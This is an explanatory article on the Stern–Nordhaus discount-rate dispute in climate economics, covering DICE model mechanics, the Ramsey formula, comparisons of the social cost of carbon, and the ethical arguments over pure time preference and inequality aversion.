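# The Discount Rate Dispute in Climate Economics and Hidden Value Choices in AI-Run Policy Models

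## How a climate-economy model prices future damage

The discount rate dispute in climate economics is about how much weight policy should give to harm decades or centuries from now. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now, while much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. To compare the two, economists put a present-day price on future damage, which depends heavily on a yearly percentage called the discount rate. In 2006 and 2007, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used similarly structured models but gave opposite advice, largely because they chose different rates. The rate partly expresses a moral view about how much later generations count, though it can look like a technical setting. Anyone who runs such a model, whether an economist or an AI system, has to enter a rate.

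Stern, a British specialist in public finance, headed the Government Economic Service when he led the *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change. Stern recalled in *The Stern Review: 20 years on* (2026) that Tony Blair, then prime minister, and Gordon Brown, then chancellor, had asked for the report. It recommended strong and early action. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had been building climate-economy models since about 1990. He assessed the report as an academic reviewer in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) and kept to the advice drawn from most earlier models, which was to make modest emissions cuts at first and much deeper ones as the world grows richer.

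### From output to welfare

Stern and Nordhaus both relied on integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, emissions, warming and damage. Economists use them to compare climate policies. Stern's team used PAGE, and Nordhaus used his own model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which is small enough for a reader to follow each link. The figures below come from the 2023 version of DICE, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

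DICE first calculates the output of the world economy, which produces a single all-purpose good from capital and labor. People either consume this good or invest it. Investment reduces consumption today but adds capital, which raises output later. Population and technology follow forecasts that the modelers supply as inputs.

Production emits carbon dioxide. The amount per unit of output falls as technology improves, even without climate policy, at first by about 1.5 percent a year. The model represents policy as a control rate, the share of emissions that society chooses to prevent. The remaining emissions enter the air. Oceans and land absorb part of them, but that part shrinks as total past emissions grow. Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration in the air adds the same amount of heating and eventually about 3 °C of warming.

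In DICE, warming then destroys a share of world output that rises with the square of the temperature increase, reaching 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 percentage points come from existing studies, 1 point comes from a study of tipping points in the climate system, and the remaining half point is the modelers' own allowance for things the studies leave out. Barrage and Nordhaus regard damage as one of the hardest issues in the field, and they warn that their curve suits warming only up to about 4 °C. The model therefore has doubtful numbers besides the discount rate, but the discount rate multiplies all the others when the damage comes late.

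Preventing emissions uses up output too. By the model's estimate, eliminating all emissions would have cost 11 percent of world output in 2020 and would cost 2.7 percent in 2100. Each further cut costs more than the one before. In the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023), the cost is proportional to the share of emissions cut, raised to the power of 2.6, so halving emissions costs about a sixth as much as eliminating them.

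Consumption is the output left after damage, abatement and investment. The model converts each period's consumption per person into utility, a number that stands for well-being, multiplies it by population, discounts it more the later the period, and adds up the periods over several centuries. A solver then adjusts the paths of saving and emissions control until no further change raises the total. The resulting policy is "optimal" in the sense that it maximizes this sum, and different weights in the sum would produce a different policy.

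Barrage and Nordhaus explain that maximizing the sum may be a way to imitate what competitive markets would do, or a way to judge which policy leaves people better off. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the output cannot tell which purpose the modeler had in mind.

### Present value and the social cost of carbon

Marking down later sums is ordinary practice in finance. The present value of a future amount is the money that would grow into that amount if someone invested it today at the discount rate. To find it, divide the future amount by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting:

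present value = future amount / (1 + r)^t

Suppose climate change will destroy $1 trillion worth of goods in 100 years. At 1.4 percent a year, the rate that Stern's assumptions imply on average, discounting divides the loss by about 4, so it is worth about $249 billion today. At 5 percent, the return on capital that Nordhaus took for a worked example, discounting divides the loss by about 131, so it is worth about $7.6 billion. A government that used the lower rate could justify spending 33 times as much to prevent the loss. The gap is this large because discounting compounds. A future sum loses half its present value every 50 years at 1.4 percent and every 14 years at 5 percent. The rates apply to sums in constant prices, so they do not correct for inflation.

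The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton. To estimate it, a modeler can run the model twice, adding a small pulse of emissions in one year of the second run, and record how much consumption the world loses in every later year. The social cost is the discounted total of those losses divided by the number of tons added. In 2022 *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated it at $185 per ton of carbon dioxide, with a range of $44 to $413, using a near-term discount rate of 2 percent.

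Modelers can also use the social cost of carbon to decide how far to cut emissions. Preventing one more ton raises welfare only as long as it costs less than the damage that ton would do. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* notes that in the standard form of DICE, this cost and this damage are equal in every period on the optimal path. Nordhaus therefore uses "optimal carbon price" and "social cost of carbon" for the same thing, and a carbon tax at that level would lead firms to make the cuts on the model's optimal path. Modelers can also set up DICE with a fixed temperature limit and have the solver find the cheapest way to stay within it.

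Readers who compare published carbon prices often overlook differences in the emissions path and the unit. One more ton does more harm in a world already heading for severe warming, so Cameron Hepburn, an environmental economist at Oxford, pointed out in *Resources* magazine that the Review's price of roughly $85 held for business as usual and would be substantially lower if the world met its targets. Hepburn's figure is per ton of carbon dioxide, while Nordhaus reports the Review's price as $311 per ton of carbon. The two figures are equivalent because burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, and $311 divided by 3.67 is about $85.

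### The Ramsey formula

So far r has been a number that somebody picked. The welfare sum shows what it consists of. In simplified form the sum is

W = Σ L(t) × e^(−δt) × c(t)^(1−η) / (1−η)

where L is population, c is consumption per person and t is the number of years from now. Two parameters do the weighing. The first, δ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which future welfare gets less weight only because it is later. At a δ of 1 percent, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for about 37 percent of the welfare of someone alive today; at 3 percent it counts for about 5 percent. The second, η, is the elasticity of marginal utility. It governs how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. (When η is exactly 1 the utility term becomes the logarithm of c.)

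The discount rate on goods follows in a few steps:

1. For a person who consumes c, a little extra consumption adds utility at the rate c^(−η), the derivative of the utility term. If η is 1, a person twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar. If η is 2, a quarter as much.
2. That utility arrives in year t, so it carries the weight e^(−δt). The value today of an extra unit of consumption in year t is therefore e^(−δt) × c(t)^(−η).
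3. Let consumption per person grow at a steady rate g, so that c(t) = c(0) × e^(gt). Substituting gives c(0)^(−η) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t).
4. This value shrinks by δ + ηg a year, and the rate at which it shrinks is the consumption discount rate.

Hence

r = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928. Population does not appear in it because an extra unit of goods shared among L people gives each of them 1/L, and the welfare sum counts all L people, so the two factors cancel. In a footnote, Nordhaus gives a version with a third term for population growth, which he sets to zero in his example. That term belongs to a welfare sum that counts the average person's utility regardless of population size.

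Of the three quantities on the right, growth, g, is a forecast, and people in 2100 will be able to measure how wrong it was. Stern's annex on the ethics of discounting treats δ and η as value judgments, and Barrage and Nordhaus call them the "two central normative parameters" of their model. No measurement taken in 2100 will show that δ should have been higher. Whether today's markets can supply values for δ and η is a separate question, on which the two camps disagree. These judgments greatly affect the result. In a regression across published estimates, *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that a rate of pure time preference one percentage point higher is associated with a social cost $112 lower per ton of carbon, or about $31 lower per ton of carbon dioxide.

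The derivation treats climate damage as a small change to an economy whose growth is already settled. Hepburn notes that climate change, or the response to it, may be large enough to alter growth, which would also change r. If consumption per person shrank, g would be negative and r would fall below δ, because future people would be poorer than people today and would benefit more from an extra dollar.

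The formula also leaves out uncertainty, so DICE-2023 adds two corrections. The first lowers the rate, because growth may be slower than expected and that is a reason to save more. This reduction is larger for years further in the future. Barrage and Nordhaus then raise the rate by half of a 5 percent risk premium, because investments in cutting emissions probably share some of the risk of the economy as a whole. With both corrections, their rate starts at 4.5 percent a year and declines over time.

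### Discounting welfare and discounting goods

The formula contains two discount rates, and both Stern and Nordhaus insist on distinguishing them. The rate δ applies to welfare, while r applies to goods. Modelers can compare r with a real interest rate.

Hepburn points out that as long as people expect consumption to keep growing, a zero discount rate on welfare still leaves a positive rate on goods. Nordhaus calculates from the Review's growth forecast that average consumption per person would rise about twelvefold, from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. If δ, the rate of pure time preference, is zero and η is 1, the welfare of a person in 2200 counts as much as that of a person today. But an extra dollar in 2200 counts for only about a twelfth of a dollar today, because it goes to someone twelve times richer. With η at 2, it would count for less than a hundredth.

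An economist can discount future dollars steeply while giving future people's welfare the same weight as that of people alive today. A figure of "3 percent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to dollars or to welfare.

In his 2006 paper, Nordhaus uses "the social discount rate" as shorthand for pure time preference, δ, while many other economists and many governments use it for the rate on goods, r. His charge that the Stern Review rests on a "near-zero social discount rate" is therefore easy to misread, since the Review's rate on goods averaged 1.4 percent and only its δ was close to zero. Nordhaus is clearer in the abstract of the published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), where he refers to a near-zero "time discount rate" and adds that the result also depends on "a specific utility function", which includes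 the parameter η.

The symbols also differ between authors. Stern's annex uses ρ for the rate on goods, while Nordhaus uses ρ for pure time preference. The DICE-2023 working paper uses δ for the rate at which capital wears out. From here on, r, δ and η have the meanings given in the first two columns, regardless of author.

| Quantity | Symbol | Stern's annex | Nordhaus, 2006 | Barrage and Nordhaus |
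|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption discount rate (on goods) | r | ρ | r | no single symbol |
| Pure time preference (on welfare) | δ | δ | ρ | ρ |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | η | η | α | ϕ |

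## How far the discount rate explains the gap between Stern and Nordhaus

Stern's team estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of world output every year, "now and forever". When they included a wider range of risks and effects, the figure rose to 20 percent or more. Nordhaus quotes these numbers from the Review's summary, where Stern's team also compared the possible disruption to the world wars and the Depression. If losses are that large, their recommendation to cut emissions sharply and at once makes sense.

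Nordhaus's models favored tightening climate policy gradually, which he calls a climate-policy ramp. He reasons that capital is productive, so for the next few decades money put into equipment, research or education earns more than money spent on cutting emissions, and a richer world can then afford deeper cuts. He still accepted much of the Review, describing its results as "correct in sign if not in size" and praising its case for a worldwide carbon price. He and Stern disagreed about how high that price should be and how soon the cuts should come.

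Stern's team set pure time preference, δ, at 0.1 percent a year and the elasticity of marginal utility, η, at 1. They expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3 percent a year, which gives a discount rate, r, of about 1.4 percent. Nordhaus's 2006 version of DICE also set η at 1, but its δ started at 3 percent and fell to about 1 percent over 300 years.

### Nordhaus's three runs

Nordhaus thought outsiders could hardly analyze PAGE, the model Stern's team had used, so he put Stern's δ into DICE instead and solved for the best policy three times. The table gives the resulting carbon prices for 2005, from his 2006 working paper.

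| Run | δ | η | Price per ton of carbon | Price per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: standard DICE | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17.12 | about $5 |
| Run 2: Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | about $43 |
| Run 3: Stern's δ, η refitted to market data | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | about $5 |
| The Review's own figure | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | about $85 |

In Run 1, the price ramps up to $84 per ton of carbon in 2050 and $270 in 2100, and the share of emissions that the best policy prevents rises from 6 percent in 2005 to 14 percent in 2050 and 25 percent in 2100. In Run 2, Nordhaus changes only δ. The 2005 price is nine times as high as in Run 1, and the best policy prevents half of all emissions by 2015.

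Run 3 has the same δ as Run 2, yet its price is almost back to that of Run 1. Nordhaus had raised η until the model matched observed growth, saving and returns on capital, which he thinks a model should do. The Ramsey formula shows why this brought the price down. At 2 percent growth, the figure in his worked example, the three runs have these discount rates on goods:

- Run 1: 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 percent
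- Run 2: 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.1 percent
- Run 3: 0.1 + 2.25 × 2 = 4.6 percent

The rates inside DICE differ a little because population grows and consumption growth varies. Run 3 discounts future goods almost as steeply as Run 1, but nearly all of the discounting comes from the expectation that future people will be richer. Capital still earns a high return in the near term, so it is better to invest first and cut emissions later.

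Nordhaus concluded that the Review's advice depends decisively on a near-zero δ. That conclusion is too narrow, because his Run 3 also has a near-zero δ and still produces the ramp. The price depends on r, and Stern's r was low because δ and η were both low. Someone could reject a δ of 3 percent on moral grounds and still get Nordhaus's price by putting enough weight on inequality between a poorer present and a richer future. But Run 1 and Run 3 give similar results only while the economy grows. If consumption per person stopped growing, the rate in Run 3 would drop to 0.1 percent, while the rate in Run 1 would fall only to its much higher δ.

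Run 2's change in δ also closes only 48 percent of the dollar gap to the Review's $311. In proportional terms it closes more of the gap, accounting for a ninefold difference and leaving a twofold one. Nordhaus wrote that he could not identify the reasons for the rest, because the two models differ and because results become extremely sensitive to other parameters when δ is near zero.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing different emissions paths. The price in Run 2 applies to a world that is already cutting emissions hard, while the Review's price, as Hepburn pointed out, applies to business as usual. In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus put the 2020 social cost at $66 per ton of carbon dioxide under current policies, about a third more than the $50 on the optimal path. The Review's damage estimates probably explain some of the rest. Nordhaus found them much higher than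 the usual ones and pointed to the Review's assumptions about catastrophic risks, health effects, a more sensitive climate and inequality between countries.

### How a loss in 2200 became a loss "now"

The Review's headline percentages also depend on δ. Nordhaus looked at its high-climate scenario with catastrophic and non-market effects, in which the average loss is under 1 percent of world output at mid-century, 2.9 percent by 2100 and 13.8 percent by 2200. For the same scenario, the Review reported a loss of 14.4 percent "now", more than in any of those years. A few further allowances raised this to the 20 percent in the summary.

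The explanation is the unit, which economists call a balanced growth equivalent. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Add up welfare over all future years along the path with climate damage, using the chosen δ and η.
2. Find a path of steadily growing consumption that would give the same total.
3. Do the same for the path without climate damage.
4. Report the percentage gap between the starting points of the two steady paths.

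The answer is a kind of annuity, a constant yearly loss that is as bad as the real, uneven one. It does not measure the loss in output today, which Nordhaus notes the Review appears to estimate at zero.

When η is 1, losing 1 percent of consumption reduces a person's utility by the same amount at any income, so growth drops out of the calculation. With a constant population, the "loss now" is roughly an average of the percentage losses in all future years, with weights that shrink by δ a year. The years after 2200 carry 82 percent of the weight at Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, but 0.3 percent at a constant δ of 3 percent.

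For a rough calculation, suppose the loss starts at zero in 2006, rises in straight lines to 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200, and then stays there forever. The weighted average of these same losses is 12.2 percent if δ is 0.1 percent, and 1.2 percent if δ is 3 percent. The Review's figure is higher, at 14.4 percent, probably because its method gives extra weight to the chance of outcomes much worse than the average.

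Nordhaus argued that such weights lead to absurd choices. Suppose that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will destroy 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that the Review's assumptions would justify a single payment today of 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. That figure looks high, since the simple weighting above gives about 8 percent, but population growth would raise the 8 percent. The payment is large because the loss never ends and the weights barely shrink over time. Nordhaus found that a loss beginning in 2400 would justify almost as large a payment.

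### Separating discounting from technology and climate

Nordhaus tested Stern's δ in his own model, keeping his own views about technology and the climate. In *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* (2012), Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues put both sets of views into a third model, RESPONSE, which has the same basic structure as DICE and PAGE. They identified three main differences between the two economists' views.

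| Setting | Nordhaus | Stern |
|---|---|---|
| δ, with η fixed at 1 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Yearly fall in the cost of cutting emissions | 0.25% | 5.22% |
| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | 3 °C | 4 °C |

By 2008 Nordhaus had moved to a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2. With growth at 1.3 percent, these values make r 4.1 percent. RESPONSE keeps η at 1, so Espagne and colleagues raised δ to 2.8 percent to get the same r. When they exchange "discounting" between the two sides, they therefore exchange the whole of r, including the disagreement over η.

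They ran all eight combinations of the three settings. These four show what discounting does by itself:

| Settings | Social cost per ton of carbon dioxide, 2010 to 2130 | Emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus | $5 to $14.5 | 16% in 2010, 25.5% in 2130 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's discounting | $36 to $95 | about half by 2130 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's discounting | $7 to $20 | begin around 2050, complete by 2090 |
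| All Stern | $45 to $103 | begin around 2020, complete by about 2070 |

Discounting accounts for most of the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's social cost of carbon, which is $40 in 2010. Applying Stern's discounting to Nordhaus's side closes $31 of that gap, and applying Nordhaus's discounting to Stern's side closes $38.

The emissions cuts depend much more on technology than on the discount rate. In every run with slow technical progress, cuts stay at or below 55 percent until 2130. In every run with fast progress, they reach 100 percent by 2100, whichever discount rate the modelers use.

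The cost assumptions explain this pattern. In the Stern setting, preventing the first ton of carbon dioxide costs $101 in 2005, and the assumed rate of progress lowers this to about $47 by 2020 and $10 by 2050. A planner who values preventing a ton at around $45 starts cutting around 2020, and one who values it at around $10 waits until about 2050. Both finish within the century because even the most expensive cuts become cheap. In the Nordhaus setting, the last ton still costs about $950 to prevent in 2100, so a carbon price of $95 leaves around half of emissions in place. Two models can therefore have the same carbon price but produce very different cuts.

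Espagne and colleagues then varied six parameters over 15,625 runs to see which matter most. A 1 percent increase in climate sensitivity (the warming from doubled carbon dioxide) raised the social cost of carbon by about 1 percent, while a 1 percent increase in δ lowered it by about 0.7 percent. They conclude that the discount rate gets too much attention. That is fair for these models in general, but it understates the role of δ in this dispute, because in their experiment Nordhaus's δ is 28 times Stern's, while the two climate sensitivities differ by only a third.

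Their experiment has other limits. By their own account, the Nordhaus settings produce carbon prices and emissions cuts only about half as large as those Nordhaus recommended, so RESPONSE exaggerates the gap between the two sides. They also gave both sides the same damage curve, although including non-market effects roughly doubles Stern's damage estimates.

Stern has come to think that the argument over weighing generations gets too much attention. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that the main reason to act is the risk of catastrophe, which standard integrated assessment models largely assume away. They favor choosing a temperature limit that avoids the worst outcomes, after checking that the world can meet it at an acceptable cost. Because this disagreement is about what kind of model to use, changing parameter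 values in DICE or RESPONSE cannot measure it. Their approach would also make the case for strong action less dependent on δ, but the Review's headline numbers did depend on δ, as the calculation for 2200 shows.

### Where DICE stands today

The best policy in DICE has moved much closer to Stern's. Stern and colleagues quote Nordhaus writing in 2018 that the model's best policy let warming pass 3 °C by 2100. In the 2023 version, the most recent according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the best policy holds warming in 2100 to 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. It prevents 39 percent of emissions in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100. The figures in Run 1, from 2006, were 14 and 25 percent, but they covered fewer greenhouse gases. The carbon price for 2050 has risen from about $23 per ton of carbon dioxide in Run 1 to $115, though inflation accounts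 for some of the increase.

Nordhaus has changed δ and η repeatedly over the same period, with much less effect on r. In 2006, δ was 3 percent and η was 1. By 2008, they were 1.5 percent and 2. The 2016 version lowered η to 1.45. In their 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus cut δ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η to 1.5, because market interest rates had fallen. The average r for 2020 to 2100 fell from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. The published version instead used the risk-adjusted rate described earlier, which starts at 4.5 percent.

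Barrage and Nordhaus made a larger change to the damage curve, nearly doubling its coefficient. They give this as a reason for both the tighter cuts and the higher social cost of carbon. Nordhaus's model thus came closer to Stern's policy while its near-term discount rate stayed about three times as high as Stern's.

The discount rate still has a strong effect within DICE-2023. When Barrage and Nordhaus held r constant, the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 came out as follows:

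| Constant r | Social cost per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

The effect of one percentage point grows as the rate falls. Going from 5 to 4 percent adds $17, and going from 2 to 1 percent adds $309. Stern's 1.4 percent lies in the steepest part of this range, where small disagreements about the rate have large consequences. At 2 percent, limiting warming to 2 °C passes the model's cost-benefit test. Barrage and Nordhaus compared their results with several other current estimates and found them quite close once the discount rates matched. This supports the view that discounting is the main source of disagreement about the carbon price, but not necessarily about how fast emissions should fall.

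The two policies are also closer in value than the dispute suggests. By Nordhaus's own standard accounting, the best policy in DICE-2023 is worth about $120 trillion more than current policy, and keeping warming below 2 °C is worth about $107 trillion more. The difference is about 0.2 percent of the present value of all future consumption. On these figures, a government that followed Stern's more cautious advice and turned out to be wrong about the discount rate would lose fairly little.

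Recent modelers treat Nordhaus's values as one option among several. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a δ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5, the pair from the 2023 working paper, as its high-discounting case. The higher rate generally led to weaker policy, but the study's main result, a case for strong precautionary cuts, held under both rates it tested.

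In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) reran an extended DICE-2023 under four sets of discounting values. They added an AI sector that speeds up growth, uses energy and helps people adapt to warming, so their results are not standard DICE results. In the "modest" case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, while in the "fast" case it sets off something like a new industrial revolution.

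| Source of the discounting values | 2025 carbon price, modest case | Peak warming, modest case | 2025 carbon price, fast case | Peak warming, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $40 | 3.3 °C | $29 | 3.5 °C |
| Survey of economists (mean) | $53 | 3.0 °C | $36 | 3.3 °C |
| Survey of philosophers (mean) | $55 | 3.0 °C | $37 | 3.3 °C |
| Stern | $118 | 2.4 °C | $76 | 2.6 °C |

The prices are per ton of carbon dioxide on the optimal path under each set of values. Stern's values now give a price about three times Nordhaus's, compared with nine times in the 2006 experiment. One likely reason is that Nordhaus's later values imply a somewhat lower discount rate. With 2.1 percent growth, as in the modest case, r is about 4.5 percent under those values and 2.2 percent under Stern's. Faster growth lowers the 2025 price in every row, as expected from the ηg term in the Ramsey formula.

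Ye and colleagues also kept the economists' discounting values and changed the damage curve. In the modest case, two alternative curves from a recent survey of damage studies gave 2025 prices of $29 and $599. That range is far wider than the gap between the prices under Nordhaus's and Stern's discounting, so in this version of the model, settling the discount rate would still leave the larger uncertainty, which is over the damage curve.

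## The two ethical parameters, time preference and inequality aversion

The parameters δ and η are value judgments, so better climate research can't settle them, though it may one day narrow the range of plausible damage curves. Most of the moral argument that followed the Stern Review was about δ, but some critics accepted Stern's δ and thought the mistake was his η.

### The case for a near-zero δ

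Stern's team reached a δ of 0.1 percent a year by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A policy is better the more well-being it leads to in total, counting everyone it affects.
2. A given amount of well-being counts the same whoever enjoys it.
3. People's date of birth makes no difference to how much their well-being counts.
4. Later generations may never exist, since humanity could die out first. A planner may give their welfare less weight for that reason and no other.
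5. The chance of extinction is about 0.1 percent a year.

A constant yearly risk of extinction works exactly like a discount rate. If the risk is δ, humanity survives for t years with probability e^(−δt). To find expected welfare in year t, a planner therefore multiplies the welfare people would have if they existed by e^(−δt). Pure time preference at rate δ applies the same factor. In *Discounting climate change* (2008), the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta traces this result to a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari.

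An annex to the Review shows the extinction risk that different values of δ would imply if that risk were the only reason for them. The last row below applies the same formula to Nordhaus's starting value of 3 percent.

| δ | Chance of extinction within 10 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
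| 3.0% | 26% | 95% |

Someone who accepts the first four steps and still wants a δ of 1.5 percent has to believe that humanity will probably be extinct within a century. Anyone who doesn't believe that needs some other reason to give later people less weight.

The 0.1 percent is little more than a guess. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, call any such estimate extraordinarily speculative. Stern's team had suggested that even 10 percent a century might be too high, since humanity could hardly have lasted this long under such a risk. Beckerman and Hepburn answer that for nearly all of that time people had no means of destroying themselves. They cite Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, who gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving this century. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, adds that a disaster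 counts even if it doesn't kill everyone, as long as it makes today's plans irrelevant.

Even odds over a century would make δ about 0.7 percent. That is probably the most that Rees's estimate can support, because policy could reduce some of the risks he had in mind, including climate change. A planner who discounted the future because of climate change would have less reason to prevent it. With Stern's other assumptions, a δ of 0.7 percent gives an r of only 2 percent, still far below Nordhaus's, so disagreement about extinction explains little of the gap between them.

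Quiggin also passes on the economist Brad DeLong's argument that with a δ as high as 2 percent a year, someone born in 1960 counts for twice as much as someone born in 1995. By the same arithmetic, the person born in 1960 counts for about 50 times as much as someone born in 2160. Quiggin points out that people in the future presumably won't agree that our welfare matters more than theirs. He thinks individuals feel much the same about their own past, and often regret choices in which their younger selves put the present first.

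Dasgupta criticized the Review sharply but found this reasoning hard to rebut. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), written days after the Review came out, he said he had little problem with a δ of 0.1 percent.

### Objections to a near-zero δ

The best-known objection uses the "wrinkle" described earlier, a yearly loss of 0.01 percent of output from 2200 onward. Nordhaus calls it "completely absurd" that Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15 percent of a year's consumption to prevent that loss.

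The payment looks less strange once the yearly losses are added up. When δ is 0.1 percent, an endless stream of equal losses counts as much as 1,000 years of them with no discounting. Losing 0.01 percent of consumption a year for 1,000 years adds up to 10 percent of one year's consumption, or slightly less here because the losses don't start until 2200. So the present generation would make one large payment to spare some forty generations a small yearly loss. A person who finds the trade absurd may be reacting to the tiny yearly figure and forgetting how many people would bear the loss.

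The example also depends on η. At an η of 1, a percentage loss weighs the same at any income, so growth makes no difference. At an η of 2, the same percentage loss matters only a twelfth as much in 2200, when people will be about twelve times richer, and even less in later years as growth continues. With growth at 1.3 percent and δ at 0.1 percent, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the justified payment from about 8 percent of a year's consumption, on the simple weighting used earlier, to about 0.05 percent. The absurdity, if it is one, comes from combining a low δ with a low η, so we can't tell from Nordhaus's example which of them to change.

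Nordhaus also worried that a low δ puts policy on a "hair-trigger", where a small revision to a guess about the far future could shift large amounts of spending today. Suppose scientists think there is a 10 percent chance that the wrinkle exists. Nordhaus calculated that removing that chance would be worth 0.0002 percent of income at conventional discount rates, but almost 2 percent on Stern's assumptions. He imagined governments reasoning about war in the same way and attacking now because a rival might acquire nuclear weapons a century later.

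The problem in these cases is mostly the forecasts. A planner who doubts a prediction about 2400 can give it a lower probability, or refuse to act on it, without deciding that people in 2400 matter less. The government that starts a preventive war would also have to count the war's lasting harm, which would weigh heavily too with a δ near zero. Still, Nordhaus has a point that a low δ makes policy depend on things nobody knows. Quiggin agrees and sees this as a limit of cost-benefit analysis in general. He suggests ending the calculation in 2050 or 2100 and recording any remaining damage as a loss of capital, including natural capital, that the next generations inherit. But somebody would have to value that inheritance, and the value would depend on how much weight they gave to the people who use it.

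Nordhaus's examples reflect a view about method that he takes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1965 Koopmans warned that optimal growth is too complicated a problem for anyone to choose a δ comfortably before knowing what the choice implies. Dasgupta works in a similar way and compares the process to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two are consistent.

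This is sensible advice, but it applies to high values of δ too. A δ of 3 percent, for example, implies that a person born in 1960 counts for about 370 times as much as one born in 2160, which many people would reject. So Koopmans's test doesn't favor Nordhaus in particular, though it is a reason not to settle δ by principle alone, which is roughly what Stern's team did.

Koopmans also proved a theorem that seems to support discounting. He showed that any ranking of endless streams of welfare must give later welfare less weight if it meets a few modest conditions, for instance that one stream is better than another if it is never lower and sometimes higher. Dasgupta points out that the theorem doesn't fix how much less weight, so a very small δ satisfies it.

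Setting δ to zero also creates a practical problem. If the future never ends, the welfare sum can become infinite under every policy, and the model then can't rank them. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, a reply to critics co-written by Stern, that a δ of 0.1 percent with an η of 1 only just avoids this. They accept that these values put strong weight on damage in the far future, and that some people won't like that.

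### Special duties and rival ethical views

Beckerman and Hepburn challenge an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it. Most people don't live by that rule. They put their children before their nephews and their nephews before strangers, as David Hume observed in the eighteenth century, and most think they are right to. Philosophers call an ethical theory "agent-relative" if what a person ought to do depends on that person's own ties and position. If people have stronger duties to those close to them, then perhaps a generation is justified in caring more about itself and its children than about distant descendants.

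Stern's team had appealed to people's feelings for their children and grandchildren. Beckerman and Hepburn reply that a mother who treats all her children equally may still put strangers second, and that someone living 200 years from now is a stranger. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who disliked calling this attitude impatience. People are impatient for things they will enjoy themselves. Caring less about a stranger's consumption in 200 years may be selfish, but Schelling thought it had nothing to do with waiting.

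Dasgupta answers that agent-relative ethics guides people in their private lives. A father may favor his own daughter when he buys a bicycle, but an official deciding climate policy has a public role and should set personal attachments aside. This answer works best within a single country. Most governments put their own citizens ahead of foreigners, and many people think they should, so it isn't obvious that a government must treat every later generation the same as the voters who elected it. But Beckerman and Hepburn admit that loyalty to one's own group has led to tribalism and racism. They also accept that future people are in the position of an unrepresented minority, which is where majority preferences are least trustworthy.

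Even if special duties justify some discounting, they may not justify the kind in DICE. Kenneth Arrow proposed that each generation give itself extra weight and weight all later generations equally. Under his scheme, people in 2400 count as much as people in 2200. A constant δ of 3 percent gives people in 2400 less than 1 percent of the weight of people in 2200, even though hardly anyone alive today has closer ties to one group than to the other.

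Beckerman and Hepburn prefer to give each successive generation less weight, perhaps down to some small constant level for everyone in the distant future. Because generations overlap, adding up these steps across the population would give a smooth curve much like ordinary discounting, at least for a while. That would support a positive δ over the next century or so, but not one that keeps shrinking people's weight forever.

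Nordhaus offers a short list of other ethical positions that he thinks Stern's team passed over:

- Each generation should leave at least as much total capital as it inherited, including nature, skills and technology as well as buildings and machines. Many different values of δ are compatible with this.
- Society should make the poorest generation as well off as possible, an idea that Nordhaus takes from Rawls. Since people expect incomes to rise, the poorest generation is probably the present one, and it should consume more now.
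- Society should plan for the riskiest path and keep the lowest point of consumption on it as high as possible. It might stockpile vaccines, grain, oil and water in case of plague or famine.

Nordhaus doesn't choose among the alternatives to Stern's ethical framework. They show that Stern's framework isn't the only reasonable one, but they don't support a time preference rate (δ) of 3 percent. One of them, maximizing the lowest level of consumption, would mean giving up the welfare sum that Nordhaus's own model maximizes.

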